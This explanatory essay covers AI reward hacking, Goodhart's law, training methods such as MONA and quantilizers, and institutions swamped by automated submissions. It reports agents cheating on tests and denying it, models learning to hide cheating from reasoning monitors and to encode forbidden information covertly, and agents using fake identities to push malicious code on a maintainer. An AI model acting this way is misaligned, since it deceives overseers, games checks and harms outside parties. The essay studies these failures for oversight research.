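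Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. The results may not apply to every model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

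### What more time would have caught

Many of these exploits were clearly visible. The boat's behavior could be seen on the screen, and o3's code and written reasoning showed its methods openly. METR adds that people sometimes need to know a task well to tell a cheat from a clever shortcut, but in these cases a competent reviewer with enough time could usually have done so. The deleted file in Gray Swan's scenario would also have been discovered if someone had checked who was using it.

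In the other cases, the evaluators needed a different kind of evidence. The robot hand's raters needed a better view, and OpenAI needed a measure of flattery, or more trust in its testers. With more time, Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have read the whole passage, but writing more simple tests might not have exposed the faulty programs.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The users in those five incidents could have been fooled because they relied on what the agent showed them, and the evidence was in logs that somebody would have had to read.

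Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. o3 admitted that its plan went against the user's wishes. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Logs also become less useful if training removes the signs that reviewers look for. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for cheating. As Vaid reports, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading this reasoning. Once the monitor's verdicts were part of the training reward, agents could score better either by cheating less or by hiding their intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation, they kept cheating and wrote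 reasoning that concealed it.

Anyone who tracked only what such a monitor flagged could mistake this for an improvement. A reviewer would have to examine the model's actions, because reading the reasoning more slowly would not reveal an intention that isn't written there. Vaid also cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), in which penalising only a model's final actions led to concealment too. METR, which cites the experiment by Baker and colleagues, warned in 2025 that penalising detected cheating could teach models to cheat in less detectable ways. It suggested fixing the flaw in the scoring software instead.

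### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

These percentages come from tests designed to find cheating, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to cheat in ordinary work. Researchers give the agents opportunities to cheat and often a strong reason to do so. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could not pass. Most programming work can be done honestly, although real projects do contain faulty tests.

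The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task, even for one model. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on its general software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of over 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. It also points out that such tests probably resemble the settings in which developers train models to get high scores, so a habit learned in training is more likely to appear in these tests than in a conversation.

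The counts can also be too low. The AI Security Institute, which did not prompt any model to cheat, used another model to look for violations and treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported from past agent tests, which removes false alarms, but it says its search may have missed other cases. A test can therefore overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work even if it misses some of the cheating that took place during the test.

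There is less evidence from real use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which the research organisation Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. This figure is closer to an everyday rate than any result from the staged tests, but it comes from only one collection of sessions and covers more kinds of behaviour than reward hacking.

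*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' public complaints. It lists 3,607 incidents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a test that an agent quietly weakened, and they can't report exploits they didn't notice.

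A low rate of cheating in ordinary use would be good news, but it would also make the remaining cases harder for people to find. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, and a reviewer reads one run in 60 and recognises half of the cheats they read. On average, the reviewer will catch one of the roughly 120 cheats in every 12,000 runs.

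## Why optimising a proxy fails, and how training can limit it

A reviewer who finds one cheat in 120 can't correct an agent by catching every cheat, so developers also need training that gives the agent less reason to cheat. This is difficult because optimising a proxy can damage the goal it stands for, even when the proxy is fairly accurate and nobody tries to exploit it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

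Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick large positive noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest player is unlikely to be the best.

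In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. The reward model learns to favour length in general, and a model optimised against it writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

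In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its connection to the goal. A company that builds many windmills where it has measured strong winds may slow the wind.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims responds to the proxy. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The coding agents that rewrote their own tests are closest to this form.

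Noise alone is a fairly mild problem. If the goal G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, an answer that scores above average is also above average on G, but on average by only a fixed share of the difference in score. That share is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better on G. Choosing the highest score is still the best policy available.

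This stops being true if the noise occasionally produces enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Optimising against a test suite is relatively safe if the suite makes only small errors in scoring each program, but not if the agent can rewrite it, because a program that does nothing can then get full marks.

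### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao and colleagues measured how these effects add up in RLHF. Asking people to judge the model throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

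They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, following these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score minus the starting model's average, and stands for the true reward. The distance d is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new answers have become. At a KL divergence of 4, a typical answer is about 55 times as likely as it was at the start. The constant α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes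 how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
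| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress, even though all the effort has achieved nothing by the last row.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4. The formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

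Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. These methods therefore have the same problem, since the human preferences in their training data still serve as a proxy.

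Gao and colleagues link α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Making the language model larger had little effect on where the peak came, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training, based on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Someone still has to decide where to stop, and they need fresh human judgements of the answers to do so, because they can't tell from the proxy score.

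The gold model was also a simplification, because it could not tire or be misled by a persuasive argument, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people rate highly and what they want. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, which is called adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Agents have since altered their own scoring software, so the curves are better evidence that a peak exists than of where it lies for a current agent.

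### What more human ratings achieve

Developers can move the peak by collecting more ratings, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in true reward in a simplified model:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons raters made, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the proxy is no longer a reliable guide, and further optimisation risks exploiting its errors.

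The researchers tested the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by increasing it from 600 to 300,000, with a large reward model again standing in for people. The best true reward grew with the square root of log M, and this formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. The 500-fold increase in comparisons roughly doubles log M, which in theory doubles the safe KL divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 40%. At 30 seconds each, 600 comparisons would take one person five hours, and 300,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

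Collecting new ratings as training changes a model's answers may help more, because developers can then fit a new reward model to those ratings. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the true reward. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

Faster training can outpace raters. Suppose people supply fresh ratings once a week, and α = 1 and β = 0.5 as before. If a week's training covers a distance of 1.85, true reward rises by 1.28. If faster computers double the distance to 3.7, true reward still rises by 1.28. If they double it again to 7.4, the week's gain is zero. The developers would have to collect ratings more often to benefit from the extra speed.

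### When the proxy leaves something out

Reward models are trained to approximate everything raters care about, but many proxies ignore some of it altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system keeps optimising such a proxy.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use those two as the proxy.

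Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly towards its proxy, this happens:

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

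At first, raising the proxy also raises total value, because the system has neglected revenue and engagement. Total value peaks when revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being are equal. The proxy can still rise after that, so the system keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until there are none left to take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy fails under quite general conditions. The main one is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds and the omitted attributes can fall low enough, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out even one attribute that people value eventually pushes total value below any given level. A better optimiser doesn't avoid this and may only get there sooner.

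*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which the proxy rewards the goal but also gives a small reward for a step towards it. In its main example, the system gets the most reward by staying at that step forever and collecting the small reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless people specify its proxy in enormous detail, and that limiting its capability reduces the danger.

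### Correcting the proxy in time

The analysis so far assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals, δ, and can then set a new proxy or switch the system off. The new proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when a small increase in either adds seven times as much value per unit of resources as a small increase in diversity. When all four attributes reach 5, no further gain is possible, and the person should switch the system off.

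This works if the system doesn't change the world too much between checks. If it changes the world at a speed of at most ε, and checks are a time δ apart, it can change the world by at most ε × δ before the next check. Total value is certain to improve as long as a change of that size keeps the world within the region where a higher proxy value still means a better outcome.

Suppose the person checks once a day, and revenue and engagement each rise by 0.1 an hour. Total value is 19.2 after one day and 19.7 after two, when the person sees that the system has gone slightly past the best point and stops it. If a system with the same goal works ten times as fast, total value peaks after four hours and drops below its starting level after six. It reaches 14.1 well before the first daily check and is still there when the person looks. Checking every 2.4 hours would restore the original result.

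The remedy requires the person to see every attribute at each check, including community well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because it is extremely hard to measure. The system must also let people change its proxy (The Off-Switch Game examines when it would) and must not waste resources. If the system could sacrifice a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, people could guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

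### Penalties for side effects

A system could also hold the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in the proxy would then be a gain in total value, and the person would have less need to react quickly. But this can prevent useful work too. In the recommendation example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for improving anything else, so total value stays at 16.

Nobody can list everything a system should leave alone, so researchers have looked for general measures of disturbance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises two of them. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that make desirable states of the world harder to reach, which discourages irreversible changes. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent additional goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could achieve them, because an action that disturbs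 many arbitrary goals is likely to disturb something people care about. Neither method needs a human to judge each action, but designers must choose a fixed weight for the penalty. The 2026 paper replaces this with a weight that adjusts during operation, and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations.

Evidence from language-model agents is modest so far. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one team that damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. Part of this improvement came from helping less, as agents granted 70.5% of requests for favours, down from 77.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents do the same favours more safely.

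### Choosing from trusted behaviour

A *quantilizer* limits how hard an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the idea, and MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces it. The announcement gives the example of an agent without such a limit, which maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

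A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what careful employees do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often employees choose it. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. If hidden harm is never negative, the expected harm from a decision is at most 1/q times what it would be for the employees. With q = 1%, it is at most a hundred times as high. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may always pick an action that an employee would take once in a billion times.

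But the limit applies to each decision, and agents make a lot of decisions. Suppose one in a million of an employee's actions does serious harm, and the ten-agent company takes 7,200 actions an hour.

| Who acts | Actions per hour | Chance of serious harm per action | Average time between serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 120 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4 working years |
| Ten agents that imitate employees | 7,200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 139 hours |
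| Ten agents that choose from the top 1% | 7,200 | up to 1 in 10,000 | as little as 83 minutes |

A quantilizer limits harm less effectively when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a leak requires two actions, each of which an employee takes one time in a thousand, independently of the other. An employee would take both one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% could take each action one time in ten, and both one time in a hundred. This is 10,000 times the employee's risk, because the risk can multiply by 1/q at each step. If the agent instead chose from the top 1% of plans for a whole hour's work, the risk could grow by at most a factor of 100. But that is much milder optimisation, and the company would need to know what hour-long plans its employees would make.

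Making q smaller also raises the possible harm much faster than the possible improvement. Choosing from the top fraction q means a KL divergence of log(1/q). Under the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved, reducing q from 1% to 0.01% raises the greatest possible improvement by about 41%. The same change raises the greatest possible harm a hundredfold.

A quantilizer's safety comes from what people have already done, so it doesn't rely on a person reacting in time. But this assumes that the behaviour stays safe when an agent copies it. Employees who issue a few unusual refunds a week may do no damage, but an agent that issues the same refunds every few minutes might empty an account before anyone looks at it. Past behaviour also offers little guidance for situations that no employee has faced, which an agent working at high speed may soon create.

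### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Training can also remove the reward for plans that people don't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit several steps ahead, even if each step looks harmless. *MONA*, or "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), stops later rewards from strengthening earlier steps.

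Under MONA, training adjusts each step to maximise only that step's immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. A step that sets up a hidden exploit earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks the step is useful, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit.

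The researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

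In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It called one applicant's finances healthy and questioned the identical finances of another. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

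The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data the original researchers released for a neural-network version of the game. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

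These results are encouraging but cover a narrow range. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and none of the experiments used human approval. A language model rated the tests, and another monitored the loan summaries. In the grid game, the researchers calculated approval from a known good strategy.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. The programming model could still have written a program that returned the expected output for each test. An agent also still gains from making a bad step look good to the overseer, as the trained models did with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than people can judge accurately.

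The overseer must also judge a step by whether it seems sensible, without looking at how it turned out. In a version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the cheating came back.

An overseer's speed matters less here than at an approval gate, because the overseer gives approval during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single judgement could even involve a research project. The number of judgements is harder to manage. At 30 seconds each, judging the 540 steps of a 45-minute run would take a person four and a half hours. Training can require thousands of runs, so developers would probably have to train a model to imitate the overseer, and that model would be another proxy.

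Heath made a first attempt at this in the grid game. With the best learned overseer, the agent never cheated but did what it was supposed to do in only 11.9% of games. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, versus about a million in the original work. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

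Even with an ideal overseer, MONA discourages brilliant strategies that people can't understand, along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2016 move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Training with MONA would have been unlikely to produce that move, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand.

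Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the AI systems available in January 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They expected that people could detect and fix most reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. Since then, OpenAI's models have exploited an internal system for more than two months before anyone noticed, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone.

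## Institutions that work at human speed

Checks on AI systems include monitoring inside companies, but also votes, public consultations, volunteer maintainers, referees and legislatures, which limit what people and their software can do. Most of these procedures date from a time when taking part required effort. Writing to a regulator took an evening and proving a theorem took months, which limited the number of submissions and showed that the people making them were serious. When software removes nearly all of that effort, or lets someone vote and act on the result in the same instant, a procedure can fail even though everybody follows its rules, as already happened before AI agents existed.

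### A majority borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk was a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one US dollar. People who deposited money in it could vote on changes to its software, and the software carried out whatever they approved. As the security firm Halborn explains, a two-thirds majority could bypass the standard process and use an emergency procedure to put a change into effect after 24 hours.

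In April 2022 an attacker made a small deposit, which gave them the right to submit proposals, and filed one that would transfer the project's assets to the attacker. They waited a day. On 17 April they did everything else in a single transaction:

1. They borrowed more than a billion dollars through a flash loan. The borrower has to repay such a loan within the same transaction, or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no security.
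2. They deposited the money in Beanstalk and received enough votes for a two-thirds majority.
3. They called the emergency function, which counted the votes and ran the proposal.
4. They withdrew the money and repaid the loan.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

The 24-hour delay worked as designed. The code in Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* counts the delay from when somebody files a proposal, so people had a day to read it but no time between the vote and its effect. Anyone who looked at the proposal on 16 April would have seen that it lacked the votes to pass. To be alarmed, they would have had to understand from the code that the proposal would empty the project, and realise that somebody could acquire a majority in an instant.

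Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* traces the failure to the software's use of each voter's holdings at the instant of the vote to measure voting power. If it had used holdings from the day of the proposal, the borrowed money would not have counted, because a flash loan cannot last from one transaction to the next. A delay after the vote would also have helped, if people could cancel the proposal or withdraw their money in the meantime.

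The attacker exploited both the speed of the attack and the voting rule. Nobody could react within one transaction. The two-thirds majority was a proxy for agreement among people with a stake in the project's future, but the attacker held a stake for only a few seconds.

The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk before the attack. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, Omniscia said afterwards that the exploited code differed from the code it had examined. Beanstalk's developers disputed this. If Omniscia was right, the audit had the familiar weakness that it took people time to do and the software changed afterwards.

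### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content, or charging companies to prioritize it. US agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, and the FCC received about 22 million.

Some 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on net neutrality were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's investigation. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that a campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted millions of fake comments in favour of repealing the net neutrality rules. The industry had hired marketing firms that collect people's details, some by offering prizes. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) adds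 that the firms impersonated millions of Americans and that the investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress.

The industry's campaign accounted for roughly 8.5 million comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million more. At one comment every ten seconds without a break, typing them would have taken almost two and a half years, so software must have submitted nearly all of them.

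No agency could have read all 22 million comments. At 30 seconds each, they would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work, and even the four million genuine ones would take about 17 years.

The 18 million fake comments made the number of comments on each side useless as a guide to public opinion, and anyone with an original point had to hope that somebody would find it. The fakes may not have changed the FCC's decision, since a consultation is not a vote and they should in principle have added nothing to the arguments. The Attorney General's office did not publish its findings until May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal.

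Software can filter out identical comments fairly easily. But a language model can write each comment differently, with its own anecdote and spelling mistakes, so a similar campaign today would be cheaper to run and harder to filter.

### Paying for bug reports

Far fewer submissions can also overwhelm reviewers if each takes a long time to check. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each.

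In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", AI-generated text that described no real problem, and only about 5% were genuine. Most of the rest were wrong, and Stenberg suspected that AI had written many of those too. At those rates, curl received roughly 54 reports in the first half of the year, of which perhaps 11 were slop and three were genuine.

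People kept sending these reports because of the bounty. Someone who spends five minutes generating a report with a 1% chance of an average award earns $11 on average. The maintainers have to check each report properly, because dismissing a real flaw could endanger everyone who uses curl.

Stenberg first tried less drastic defences. He added a question about AI use to the report form, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

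The slop then stopped, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High-Quality Chaos*, but the workload did not fall. In a remark from early April that Willison quotes, Stenberg said the slop had been replaced by a "plain security report tsunami", that many of the reports were "really good", and that he was spending hours a day on them. Ending the bounty payments probably discouraged people who were guessing, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws over the same months, so the end of the payments may explain only part of the improvement.

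The first flood of reports exploited curl's review process, and the second arrived faster than maintainers could review it. Withdrawing a reward can deal with junk, but maintainers can't ignore correct reports. They must either find more time or leave known flaws unfixed. The flaws found in curl in the last few years have at least been modest, all rated low or medium, and the last serious one dates from October 2023.

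### 722 manuscripts in a day

Mathematics depends even more on patient readers. Before publishing a proof, a journal asks one or two specialists to check it, which often takes months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

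A specialist who could check one manuscript per working week would need about 15 years to check all 722. Specialists also have their own research to do, and for some of the topics, only a few people in the world can act as referees. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The error rate can't be inferred from these withdrawals, which make up 0.4% of the collection, because nobody could have refereed all 722 manuscripts in a day. The case also shows how a mistake spreads when one machine writes many papers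 that build on each other. A referee who received only one of the dependent papers might have accepted the faulty construction without checking it.

A referee doesn't have to follow an argument line by line if a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language in which the author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier definitions and results it has already checked. A sign error that breaks the argument can't get through, no matter how long the proof is or how confidently the author wrote it.

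A person still has to read the statement of the theorem. Lean checks that the code proves its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the manuscript. If someone defines a term slightly wrong, the result may be true but trivial. The reader should also check that the proof doesn't assume the difficult part as an extra axiom. This is still much less work than refereeing, since the statement may be a page long when the proof is hundreds of pages.

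OpenAI could save referees most of those 15 years by supplying Lean code for every proof. An institution can therefore protect itself by making submitters do the work of verification. A journal might refuse long machine-written proofs without such code, and a software project might refuse bug reports without a test that reproduces the flaw.

This works best where people can state exactly what they want. Fixed rules determine whether a theorem is true, and a test can show that a program crashes. The FCC could not run a comparable check on whether a comment expressed somebody's real opinion.

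### The maintainer who refused

In a July 2026 incident, human review held against AI agents that were trying to get past it. The UK's AI Security Institute was running a hacking challenge to measure what several models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the institute's report, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

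One target was an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that no harm resulted. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested, so the counts don't describe ordinary use.

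The maintainer did better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. With a single case, this could be luck, but the maintainer was also in a better position. Nothing enters the project until the maintainer accepts it, and no deadline makes acceptance automatic. The testers were approving steps in work they had asked an agent to do, whereas the maintainer hadn't asked for this change and lost nothing by rejecting it. Maintainers also know their own code, so they are more likely to notice a change that doesn't belong.

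The fake identities, like the fake comments of 2017, were meant to simulate demand. The identities failed because acceptance depended on the code, not on how many people seemed to want it.

Persistence can wear this defence down. In 2024 a software engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. In the years before, accounts that were probably fake had complained that the tool's overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually shared control with the person who later added the back door. People ran that campaign by hand, but agents could run similar ones against many projects at once, and against maintainers who, like Stenberg, already spend hours a day on reports.

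### Asking for time

The slowest check is public control over how fast companies develop AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated the mismatch in speed between AI and lawmaking with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Within four years, he wrote, AI models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the software at the leading AI companies. Legislatures often take about that long over a single law.

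On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter for a way to pace AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the letter's launch, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems take over that research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

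By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he had seen from the intrusion into Hugging Face how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

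He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were still not rushing to act.

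On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do a great deal of good. Instead, the law would require:

- assessments of each model's risks;
- testing and audits by outsiders;
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
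- a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to develop the next one;
- limits on the overall pace of development.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

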